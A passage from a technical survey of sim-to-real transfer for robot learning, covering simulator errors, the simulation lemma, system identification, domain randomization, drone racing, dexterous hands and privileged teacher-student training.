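Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful because it reinforces actions that earn more reward as a result of those errors. Suppose again that the simulated mug rests on a table that behaves like a spring. If the gripper pushes the mug a few millimetres into the table and lets go, the spring throws it into the air. Among millions of attempts, one may happen to do this and land the mug on the shelf sooner than careful lifting would. The attempt earns a high reward, so the learning algorithm makes the same actions more likely, and later attempts refine the throw. The reward does not indicate that the throw depends on a fault in the contact model. On a real table, the gripper would just press down on the mug.

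Selecting policies by their simulator scores has a similar effect even without such a spectacular trick. For example, 1,000 policies might all score 50 on the real robot, while the simulator's errors shift each score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy that does best in the simulator would then score about 66 there and still 50 on the robot. Real training doesn't pick from a list of unrelated policies, but it also favors whatever scores highest in the simulator, whether the score comes from skill or from simulator error.

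Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy of this kind can endanger the robot and people nearby. A common precaution is to penalize large commands and abrupt changes between consecutive commands, so that throws and violent shaking bring less reward. Varying the simulator during training also helps, because a trick that works with one contact stiffness may fail with another.

Trial and error can't have steered ForceVLA towards the simulator's faults, because it learned by imitating scripted demonstrations. It presumably failed at the whiteboard because the simulated forces were too different from the real ones.

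### The simulation lemma

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how large the performance gap can get. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, which can stand for the simulator and the real world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulator's reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state, and its distribution over next states is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to the same event. In a slightly different notation from theirs, the lemma is that for every policy,

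$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose the rewards are exact, the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the transition error $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The highest possible return is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, and the lemma allows a gap of $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$ between the simulated and real returns. The bound therefore allows a simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step to predict a nearly perfect return for a policy that achieves almost nothing in the real world.

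The number is so large because a wrong next state can eliminate all the reward that would have followed, up to about 100 points. A 1% transition error can therefore remove about one point per step, over what this discount makes effectively 100 steps. Reward errors don't carry over to later steps. If the transitions were exact and each reward were wrong by 0.01, the gap could be at most one point.

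Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the danger, because it charges for the same loss repeatedly. A robot that has already broken the mug can't break it again at the next step. When they keep track of the probability that has already gone astray, they get

$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which is about 50 in the example. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general, by constructing a case that reaches it. In one world, the robot earns one point at every step forever. In the other, each step also carries a 1% risk of slipping into a state that pays nothing and has no way out.

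A bound of half the possible return is still a weak guarantee, and it applies to the difference between a single policy's returns in the simulator and the real world. The best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the bound, which is again nearly 100.

### Why transfer often works anyway

Robots can recover from most slips. If the 1% risk stays the same but the robot has a 20% chance at each later step of getting out of the bad state, recovery takes five steps on average and the expected return is about 95.5. The error in the simulator's predictions is as large as before, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 4.5.

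Robots recover through feedback. If the mug ends up 2 cm to the left of where the simulator would have put it, the next camera image shows it there, and the policy can adjust. A robot that replayed fixed commands would keep the error to the end. Joint controllers also correct errors, much more often than the policy does. Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that faster joint controllers improve transfer in manipulation.

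The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the largest error in every state. A simulator may be nearly exact for an arm moving through the air and badly wrong once the gripper touches something. But feedback is little use when a mug has already broken or the observation arrives too late. A drone that clips a gate at 100 km/h is close to the worst case, so an accurate simulator helps before the flight.

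### System identification

The oldest way to make a simulator more accurate is system identification, which means estimating its physical parameters from measurements of the real system. A typical procedure has these steps:

1. Engineers choose the unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the friction in a joint, the mass of a load, or the delay between a command and the movement.
2. They move the real robot and record its commands and states.
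3. They send the same commands to the simulated robot, starting from the same state.
4. They calculate how far the two movements differ.
5. They change $\theta$ and repeat the simulation until the difference stops shrinking.

For the comparison, they can use what Aljalbout and colleagues call the offline replay error, the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over the $T$ steps of the recording:

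$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2.$$

Suppose a robot pushes a mug to a speed $v$ of 0.5 m/s and lets go, and the mug slides a further distance $d$ of 4 cm. On a level table, $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so the friction coefficient $\mu$ is about 0.32. The mass cancels out, so it has to be measured separately, for example by lifting the mug. If the table slopes down by one degree in the direction of the push but is modelled as level, the estimate of $\mu$ is about 0.02 too low. The simulated mug will then slide the right distance only when pushed in that direction.

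Aljalbout and colleagues describe a recent trend towards repeating system identification, in which engineers run the trained policy on the real robot, use the new recordings to improve the parameter estimates, and train again. But system identification can only adjust quantities that the simulator already contains. For example, if the simulator models a fingertip as rigid, changing the friction coefficient won't make it flatten. Yang, Chen and colleagues give this as a reason why the method has limited value for tasks that depend on contact.

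### Learned corrections

If the equations themselves are wrong, engineers can train a model to correct them, which is called a residual model. For every recorded step, they let the simulator predict the next state and subtract the prediction from what really happened. A neural network $g$ learns to predict this difference from the state and action, and they add its output to the simulator's prediction $f$:

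$$s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t).$$

The policy then trains in the corrected simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues mention networks that add missing air forces to simulations of fast quadrotors (drones with four propellers), and one that corrects the simulation of a soft arm driven by compressed air.

A network $h$ can also correct the simulator's input, so that $s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, h(s_t, a_t))$. If a real joint moves only nine tenths as far as commanded, $h$ reduces each simulated command by a tenth. Engineers can instead leave the simulator unchanged and use a network on the robot to convert each of the policy's commands into one that makes the real arm move as the simulator predicted.

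The classic example of learning the action side from data comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The combined behavior of the motor, gears, spring and control electronics in each joint is hard to describe with equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo and colleagues recorded the real joints in motion and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque. The network's inputs were the joint's recent speeds and the recent differences between its commanded and actual angles. The history matters because a motor that lags is still responding to earlier commands.

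Hwangbo and colleagues then put the network into the simulator, between the policy's commands and the rigid-body physics. They didn't need to know which filters or limits the electronics contained, because the recorded torques already included their effects. They trained the policy entirely in simulation and then used it to control the real ANYmal robot, which followed speed commands, ran faster than it had before, and got up after falls.

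### Drone racing from 2023 to 2026

The best-known success of a corrected simulator is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel. As New Atlas reported in *For the first time, AI dominates humanity's best in a real-world sport*, Swift learned a course of seven gates by flying 100 simulated drones at once, which gave it the equivalent of a month of continuous flying in less than an hour. The team then fine-tuned the policy with data from real flights to account for effects such as air turbulence and poorer images. Swift set the fastest time in head-to-head races against two world champions and a three-time Swiss champion.

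Swift won 15 of 25 races, according to the team's own paper (Kaufmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), so "dominates" is too strong a word. Most of its ten losses were due to collisions with a gate or the opponent. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *Дрон с искусственным интеллектом разгромил чемпионов мира в гонках* that slight changes in the hall's lighting immediately made Swift perform worse, but it gives no figures.

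Swift raced on its own team's course. In April 2025, drones from several teams competed against each other and human pilots in a 100 by 30 metre hall in Abu Dhabi with 11 gates. The organisers allowed no external positioning system. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning drone from Delft University of Technology, which came first in the time trial, the drag race and the contest with human pilots. The drone completed two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached about 102 km/h, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

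Guido de Croon, one of the drone's developers, told Live Science that its control network trained in a simplified physics simulator with no simulated images. A separate system on the drone estimates its position and motion from the camera and motion sensor, and the control network receives only this estimate. The team therefore did not need realistic graphics and could run a very fast simulation.

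The network also sends its commands directly to the motors, whereas earlier systems sent them through a conventional flight controller, as Tom's Hardware explained in *AI drone beats human champions for the first time*. The developers value this because it lets the drone fly closer to its physical limits. It should also simplify the simulation, which no longer has to model the flight controller, although errors in the motor model then affect the policy more directly.

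In a four-drone race, the Delft drone came only third because it had no way to avoid collisions, a problem that more accurate motor physics would not have fixed. The team seems to have solved it by January 2026, when it won the main multi-drone race at the next championship. But the humans had caught up too. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that the pilot MinChan Kim beat an AI drone in a best-of-nine series that went to the final race. The best humans and the best drones seem about equal on this kind of course. That is remarkable for policies that learned mostly or entirely in simulation, but a racecourse consists of identical gates in known positions, and touching anything is a mistake.

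### Rebuilding a scene from images

In household tasks, a robot usually has to touch objects whose shapes are not known in advance. Real-to-sim reconstruction builds a simulated copy of a particular scene from images. The copy needs the right geometry, and objects like doors also need hinges and limits of movement. If the policy uses camera images, the copy also has to look like the real scene. Traditionally, someone had to scan each object from many sides.

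*ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the scan with a single picture. A camera on the robot's wrist takes a colour and depth image of an object the robot has never handled, and the user clicks on the object. A generative model predicts how the other sides look and produces a complete 3D shape in about ten seconds. The shape's size is unreliable, so the program scales it to fit the measured depth. The robot scans the background beforehand.

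The user also specifies where the object should end up. Then 256 robots practise in parallel in the simulated copy. The reward is the same for every task and increases as the points on the object approach their target positions. To save time, the policy doesn't learn how to reach the object. Instead, the program samples many places where the gripper could touch the generated shape, discards those that would cause a collision, and chooses one with a high predicted total reward. An ordinary motion planner moves the gripper there, and then the learned policy takes over. In a test of sliding a bowl, training without this shortcut had made hardly any progress after half an hour.

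On the real arm, a second camera tracks the object using the generated shape. The policy receives the object's estimated position and orientation, the same kind of input as in the simulator, so it doesn't have to process images.

Kapelyukh and colleagues tried six tasks, including rolling a can up a ramp, pulling a bottle from a crowded shelf, and nudging a book over the edge of a box before grasping it. They made ten attempts at each task, generating a new shape and training a new policy every time. The robot succeeded in 87% of attempts, after an average of 119 seconds of training. It did worse when they replaced the generated shape with only the visible part of the object's surface, or with the most similar model from a database. One task required pushing a bowl from its far side, which the camera had never seen.

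They also trained policies to open a microwave, using either a generated shape or a careful manual scan. Policies trained on the scan succeeded more often, but those trained on the generated shape still succeeded 80% of the time, and the shape took 23 seconds to make, compared with 443 seconds for the scan. However, they supplied the hinge data, so the program did not have to work out how the door moved.

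### How long a fitted simulator stays valid

A simulator fitted to one table on one afternoon may be wrong in the next room or the following month. Gears wear, motors warm up and batteries age. The simulator may also be less accurate for a new policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for models learned from recordings, whose bound has one term for the model's error and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that made the recordings. For example, recordings of a drone in gentle flight are a poor guide to how it behaves at full speed, and training for speed moves the policy away from gentle flight. Repeating the fitting with new recordings reduces this problem but takes more time on the real robot.

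The objection is weaker for parts of the simulator that describe the robot itself. ANYmal's joint network models its motors, which stay the same in any building, so engineers only need to refit it when the hardware changes. But they have to measure the friction between a mug and a table again for each new table.

*ZeroBot* offers another answer, because a robot that can rebuild its simulator in seconds and train in two minutes doesn't need the old simulator to stay valid. This also partly addresses the worry about navigation robots that had trained in a reconstruction of their destination, since a kitchen robot could make its own reconstruction on arrival. For each new task, a person only has to click once and set a target position, at least for single rigid objects that the camera can see clearly against a still background.

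The method is fast, but it trains each policy from scratch, so the robot learns nothing from one mug about the next, and two minutes is still a long time to wait for a robot to move a bowl. The fitting also covers only shape and position. Kapelyukh and colleagues gave every object the same mass, which worked because their tasks tolerated the error, as with the mug that weighed twice as much as expected. A robot that has to pour from a kettle needs to know whether it is full or empty, and the two look the same from outside.

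## Training across many varied simulators

A robot that can't see whether a kettle is full can still lift it safely if it has practised with full and empty kettles. Domain randomization gives a policy this kind of practice by training it in many simulators with different values for the physical parameters. Engineers hope the real world will then look like one more variation. System identification instead looks for the one correct value of each parameter.

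Let $\xi$ stand for all the settings of one simulator, such as masses, friction coefficients and lamp positions, and let $p$ be the distribution from which engineers draw them. If $J(\pi_\theta;\xi)$ is the expected return in that simulator of a policy with network weights $\theta$, the objective in *Physical AI* is, in slightly simpler notation,

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big].$$

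One attempt might start with a 250 g mug, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a camera tilted by two degrees, and the next with other values. The policy doesn't receive these numbers.

Because the objective is an average, it can favour a policy that gives up on rare cases. Suppose one policy earns 100 points in 99% of the simulators and nothing in the rest, while a more careful one earns 90 points in all of them. Their averages are 99 and 90, so domain randomization prefers the first. Adversarial training prefers the second, because it optimises for the worst case:

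$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\xi}\; J(\pi_\theta;\xi).$$

In one version that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, a second agent performs the minimisation. It learns to apply the disturbances that most destabilise the robot, while the policy learns to withstand them.

Domain adaptation needs data from the real robot. For example, engineers can record real camera images and train the image encoder until its outputs for simulated and real images have similar distributions, so that the policy receives familiar inputs on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these methods mainly adapt the policy to different observations, not necessarily to different physics. Matching distributions can also pair the wrong images, for instance if the gripper holds a mug in half the simulated images but in almost none of the real ones.

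### What engineers vary

The ranges below come from four papers. *SimVLA* (2026) trains robots to move around kitchens and handle objects, and *SwingBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to swing by its arms. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) presents a learning algorithm for robot controllers. The oldest, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), trains OpenAI's robot hand entirely in simulation.

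| Setting | Range | System |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 5° either way | *SimVLA* |
| Mass of the robot's base | 85% to 115% of the standard value | *SwingBot* |
| Friction in the joints | 30% to 200% of the standard value | *SwingBot* |
| Delay of motor commands | 0 to 10 ms | *Flow Policy Gradients* |
| Size of the cube | 49 to 66 mm | Akkaya and colleagues |
| Mass of the cube | 36 to 158 g | Akkaya and colleagues |
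| Gravity | 6 to 14 m/s² | Akkaya and colleagues |

Gravity is about 9.8 m/s² in any laboratory, so varying it presumably makes up for errors elsewhere in the simulator.

Akkaya and colleagues also varied lighting, materials, backgrounds and camera positions when training the network that located the cube in camera images. Without this variation, the network's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, no better than guessing. With it, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

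To simulate sensor noise, they drew one error at every step and another once per attempt. The second imitates a badly calibrated depth camera, whose error stays the same throughout an attempt, so a policy can't average it out. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains a robot hand from a single human demonstration, adds errors to the object's apparent position and size and delays the observations.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five visual factors. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying the background, lighting and clutter, though varying all five worked best on real robots. Drawing new backgrounds and camera positions for every image, instead of once per attempt, raised real-world success by roughly 3% to 8%. The same approach doesn't suit friction, because a policy can only estimate how slippery a cup is if the friction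 stays the same for a while.

### Robust and adaptive policies

Suppose a gripper holds a 0.3 kg cup between two fingers. Each finger presses with force $N$, and friction lets it carry up to $\mu N$ of the cup's weight $mg$. The cup stays in place if

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

Each finger must press with about 2.9 newtons if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5, and about 7.4 newtons if it is 0.2. If the cup is sturdy, a robust policy can press with 8 newtons every time without estimating the friction.

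If the cup crushes at 5 newtons, no fixed force suits both cases, because 8 newtons crushes the cup and 4 newtons is too little to hold a slippery one. An adaptive policy can press with 4 newtons, lift the cup a few millimetres and check whether it slides. If the cup doesn't slide, the policy carries it away. If it does, the policy has to try something other than squeezing, such as hooking a finger under the base, since any force that would hold the cup would also crush it.

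This requires memory. Once the gripper has put the slippery cup back on the table, the camera image and joint angles may be the same as before the test. A policy that uses only the latest observation would squeeze the cup and lift it again, over and over. A recurrent network avoids this by carrying a list of numbers $h_t$ from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(h_t).$$

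Here $z_t$ is the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. In POMDP terms, friction is part of the state that no sensor measures, and $h_t$ takes the place of the belief. If remembering a slip leads to more reward, training favours weights that preserve some trace of it in $h_t$, so nobody has to program the network to record friction.

A policy could also avoid the problem by hooking a finger under every cup. That would be robust, but slow and awkward for cups that don't need it.

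### OpenAI's robot hand, 2018 to 2019

According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a simulated hand solved the cube in July 2017, two months after the project began. The real hand took another 27 months. In 2018, the real hand learned to turn a plain block to requested orientations. The 2018 policy averaged 43 orientations in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, and 19 on the real hand.

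The team had set the randomization ranges for the block by hand, over months of trial and error. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again in 2019, after changes to the hand and its surroundings, its average fell to 4. They replaced the hand-set ranges with automatic domain randomization, which works as follows:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, measured on the real hand where possible.
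2. The program regularly picks one parameter and sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their ranges.
3. It records how well the policy does there, and averages the results once it has enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end of the range outwards. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards.
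5. The policy keeps training on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

A policy that trained this way for two weeks averaged 13 orientations on the real hand. One that trained equally long on the hand-set ranges averaged 3, although it did slightly better in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to the hand-set ranges, because the team had tuned them for earlier hardware and hadn't adjusted them to the new hardware. On the earlier hardware, they had given 19. Only the longest automatic run clearly beat that, with an average of 32.

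For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues trained with 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. They tested each policy on the real hand ten times. The hand started from a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. A full scramble took 43 steps, of which 26 turned a face and 17 flipped the cube to bring another face to the top.

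| Training | What read the faces' angles | Average steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
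| Automatic ranges, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI announced a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles. With ten trials, a 60% result is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 83%. Most scrambles need fewer than 26 face turns, so the full test was unusually hard.

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy learned only to carry them out with its fingers. Training with varied physics had enabled the policy to work on a real hand, but sensing remained a separate problem that required special equipment. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most tests the cube sent the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. Cameras and a neural network always estimated the cube's position and orientation. When they also had to estimate the face angles, the best policy completed fewer than half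 as many steps, and the team still had to cut a corner from each centre sticker so that a single image could show how far a face had turned.

Akkaya and colleagues found good evidence that the policy adapted. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Erasing the network's memory partway through made the next flip slow again. They counted only attempts that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, the harder simulators would have dropped out of the average, and even a policy without memory would have seemed to improve.

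They also trained a small second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at first but rose above 80% after the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

OpenAI suggests that wide ranges might produce this behavior because the network has to learn to identify the simulator it is in if no single way of moving works in every simulator and it is too small to memorise a solution for each one. The results fit this explanation, since the second network could predict the cube's size from the policy's memory more accurately as the ranges became wider. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wider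 ranges from that of longer training.

### Dexterous hands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robot hands needs much less computing. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Hong and Zhang (2026) trained their policies for a million steps on one consumer graphics card. They first trained a model on recordings of human hands to predict how the hand and object should move, then used reinforcement learning to reward the policy for following that prediction. They adjusted the simulated motors to match the real ones, and varied friction, the objects' size and weight, and the noise in the observations. The policies ran on real robot hands without further training.

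| Task | Simulation | Real hands |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object and lifting it 10 cm | 84% | 77% |
| Turning a hinged part by 30° | 66% | 53% |
| Grasping without touching an obstacle | 66% | 63% |

The losses are small on average, but success with everyday hinged objects such as a laptop fell from 53% to 35%. Hong and Zhang also tested earlier systems from 2025 on the grasping task. ViViDex's success rate fell from 66% in simulation to 33% on the real hand, whereas AdaDexGrasp's fell only from 56% to 55%. Hong and Zhang didn't test their own method without randomization, so the results don't show how much randomization contributed.

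Grasping is also easier than turning a Rubik's Cube with the fingers of one hand. The camera system tracked each object using a 3D model of its shape, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would first have to obtain such models.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, come closest to the example of the cup. Their five-fingered hand follows a command for how hard to grip, estimating the force from touch sensors and motor current. They measured how current relates to torque, then varied the motors' strength and speed limits in simulation to allow for manufacturing differences and temperature. The policies worked on the real hand without further training. They say this is the first time anyone has transferred controlled grip force from simulation to a real multi-fingered hand in this way.

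The same hand can rotate a cube between its fingers. One version of the policy does this without measuring the cube's orientation, while another uses a motion sensor inside the cube, similar to OpenAI's solution.

Other results are more tentative. Policies from *DexLink* (2026) lifted four real objects, including two not used in training, but the paper calls this evidence preliminary because the policies attempted each object only ten times. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), which trains a hand to catch objects, reports that transfer remains unreliable for fast movements because high-speed contact is abrupt and partly random. The adaptive strategy for the cup would help little there, since a hand catching a cup can't test its grip with a trial lift first.

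### Who chooses the ranges?

One objection to domain randomization is that it replaces measuring parameters with guessing their ranges. The ranges carefully chosen for OpenAI's 2018 policy became useless when the equipment changed. Widening the ranges automatically removes much of this work, but people still choose which parameters to vary and how well the policy must do before a range grows. A range also grows whenever the policy does well enough in simulation, whether or not the real world varies in that way.

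Language models can help choose the simulator's settings. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that DrEureka uses a language model to set the ranges and matches human-designed settings for robot hands. In *DexSim2Real*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a model to rate how realistic the simulator looks and a search algorithm to adjust the settings. Rating appearance seems well suited to tuning lighting and textures, but a simulated cup can look realistic and still have the wrong friction.

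Choosing which parameters to vary, and how widely, still takes some trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varies fewer parameters than a related system but over wider ranges, because this makes tuning easier. Varying the motor controller settings brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle.

### Does variation make policies timid?

Suppose a wheeled robot must always be able to stop within a metre. Its top speed is $\sqrt{2\mu g \times 1\text{ m}}$, or 3.1 m/s on a floor with friction 0.5 and 2.0 m/s with friction 0.2. A robust policy that trains on both floors and avoids every collision drives at 2.0 m/s everywhere, even if the real floor is never slippery. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a general reference on robot control, warns that broad randomization ranges can cause such caution and make training harder.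 It recommends measuring what can be measured and randomizing only what remains uncertain, as Hong and Zhang did.

It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters. For instance, *SwingBot* lists static friction from 0.6 to 1.0 for the robot's surfaces and dynamic friction from 0.7 to 1.1. Drawing the two values independently would often make a surface harder to keep sliding than to start sliding, which is rarely true of real materials. The bicycle paper describes a standard routine that prevents this by lowering the dynamic value whenever it exceeds the static one.

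Adaptive policies can also avoid excessive caution, because a robot that has tested the floor can drive as fast as the floor allows. In OpenAI's experiments, policies trained with wider ranges performed better on the real hand and did not become overly cautious. Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster than starting with wide ones. The bicycle policies performed about as well in simulation with randomization as without it. Excessive caution therefore seems to be a risk mainly when a policy has no memory or cannot test its surroundings before committing to an action.

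### Effects that the simulator leaves out

The most serious limitation is that engineers can only vary what the simulator contains. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of every randomized parameter on the robot's motion can be written as an extra joint torque, $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\xi)$, which depends on the state $s$ and the parameter values $\xi$. For example, a simulated forearm made 10% heavier moves like the standard forearm with an extra torque acting on its joints. The simulator's equations determine which torques are possible. If they contain no term for the jerky resistance that some motors show at certain angles, no choice of $\xi$ will produce it.

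Cha and colleagues therefore add torques from a small neural network with random weights. They draw new weights for each attempt, so the policy has to cope with a different disturbance each time, which depends on how the robot is moving. Unlike the learned corrections used for ANYmal, this method needs no data from the real robot. They report that it made a 1.8-metre humanoid more robust than existing methods did, both in simulation and in reality.

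The idea isn't new, since OpenAI had already used random networks to represent physical effects missing from its simulator. Its robot hand could also still turn and flip the cube under conditions that weren't in its training, such as wearing a rubber glove or having some fingers tied together, although the team didn't measure how often it succeeded.

Random torques also have limits. Someone has to choose how strong they may be, which brings back the problem of hand-set ranges. They also act only on the robot's joints, so they can't reproduce the many effects that the simulator leaves out of the objects around it, such as the denting of a paper cup.

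## Training with information the robot will not have

Domain randomization picks a friction coefficient for each simulated attempt but doesn't give it to the policy, because a real robot won't receive it either. The simulator still stores the coefficient, so the training program can use it without giving it to the policy. Privileged information is information about the state that is available during training but never given to the deployed policy. Examples are friction coefficients, contact forces, and the exact position of a mug that the gripper hides from the camera.

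### A critic that sees the state

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the robot will still earn, which gives the actor feedback before the attempt is over. If $V$ is the critic's estimate, a common measure of how well an action turned out is

$$\delta_t = \mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

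Suppose moving the gripper behind a mug earns no reward but raises the critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. With a discount of 0.99, $\delta_t$ is about 0.19, so the algorithm makes that movement more likely.

Engineers can discard the critic once training ends, as *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) points out. It can therefore use information that the robot will lack. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) describes the method:

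1. The simulator starts an attempt from a known state and renders a camera image of it.
2. The actor chooses an action from the image, with some random noise added so that it tries new things.
3. The simulator computes the next state, its image and the reward. The program stores the states as well as the images.
4. The critic trains on the stored states, and the actor trains on the stored images with the critic's estimates as feedback.

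The critic doesn't have to learn to find a mug among pixels, so its estimates become useful sooner. The 2017 paper reports much better performance and transfer of more complex behaviors to real robots. However, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) argues that each camera image in those tests gave an almost complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. The tests are good evidence that a critic with access to the state helps an actor learn to interpret images, but little evidence about whether it helps an actor deal with facts that the images don't show.

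### A teacher that sees the state

The best evidence on facts a robot can't sense comes from legged robots, which can't see how slippery the ground is or whether it will give way. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained the four-legged ANYmal to walk over rough ground without cameras or lidar. Their method, which its inventors had called "learning by cheating", became known as privileged learning in work on four-legged robots, according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024).

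1. A teacher policy trains in simulation by reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's ordinary readings, it receives the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction, and any pushes that the simulator applies.
2. Part of the teacher's network compresses this privileged information into a short list of numbers, $\bar{\ell}_t$. The rest of the network uses the list to choose an action, $\bar{a}_t$.
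3. A student policy receives only what the real robot can measure, mainly joint angles and body motion, over the last two seconds.
4. The student controls the simulated robot. In every situation that it gets into, the program records what the teacher would have done there.
5. The student trains to reproduce both the teacher's action and the teacher's list, by reducing

$$\|\bar{a}_t - a_t\|^2 + \|\bar{\ell}_t - \ell_t\|^2.$$

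The student has to control the robot during training because a good teacher rarely stumbles, and a student that learned only from the teacher's walks would see few examples of how to recover.

Lee and colleagues also trained the same type of network as the student directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It didn't learn to balance or walk, whereas the same network trained with a teacher did well. They had reused the teacher's training settings and stopped after what they considered a reasonable time, so better settings or today's faster simulators might narrow the difference.

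The finished controller drove two ANYmal robots through four 60-minute missions in DARPA's underground competition without a failure. It had been trained only on rigid ground, but robots using it also walked through mud, snow and running water. The simulator included the learned model of ANYmal's joints, but Lee and colleagues found that this model and domain randomization were not enough for rough terrain.

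To see what the student's internal numbers encoded about its surroundings, they also trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from those numbers. When a front foot hit a step, the reconstructed ground ahead became higher and more uncertain. The robot then lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm, compared with at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, although nobody had programmed such a reflex. A controller with two seconds of memory also strayed 35.5% less than one with 20 milliseconds when something pushed the robot sideways for five seconds.

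A robot without sight can react to a step only after bumping into it, and it will walk off a cliff if commanded to. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the student a height map of the ground, built from depth cameras or lidar. The teacher trained with exact terrain data, while the student's map contained noise, systematic errors and gaps. The student had to learn when to rely on the map and when to rely on what it sensed through its legs.

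In real use, the maps were often badly wrong. A reflective metal floor showed up as a trench, overhanging branches showed up as tall obstacles, and snow could leave the map empty. The robot still didn't fall in any of these places. It walked a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people, with stops only for a loose shoe and battery changes.

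| | Without a height map (2020 controller) | With a height map (2022 controller) |
|---|---|---|
| Height of step before success drops | about 20 cm | 30.5 cm |
| Top speed on flat ground | 0.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.6 rad/s | 3 rad/s |

### Rapid motor adaptation

Another method, rapid motor adaptation, keeps the policy trained with privileged information and replaces only its privileged input. *RMA* (2021) introduced it for four-legged robots.

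1. An encoder $\mu$ compresses the hidden conditions $e_t$, such as friction and load, into a short list $\ell_t = \mu(e_t)$. A base policy learns to walk using this list and the robot's ordinary readings.
2. A second network $\phi$, the adaptation module, estimates the list from the robot's last $k$ states $x$ and actions $a$:

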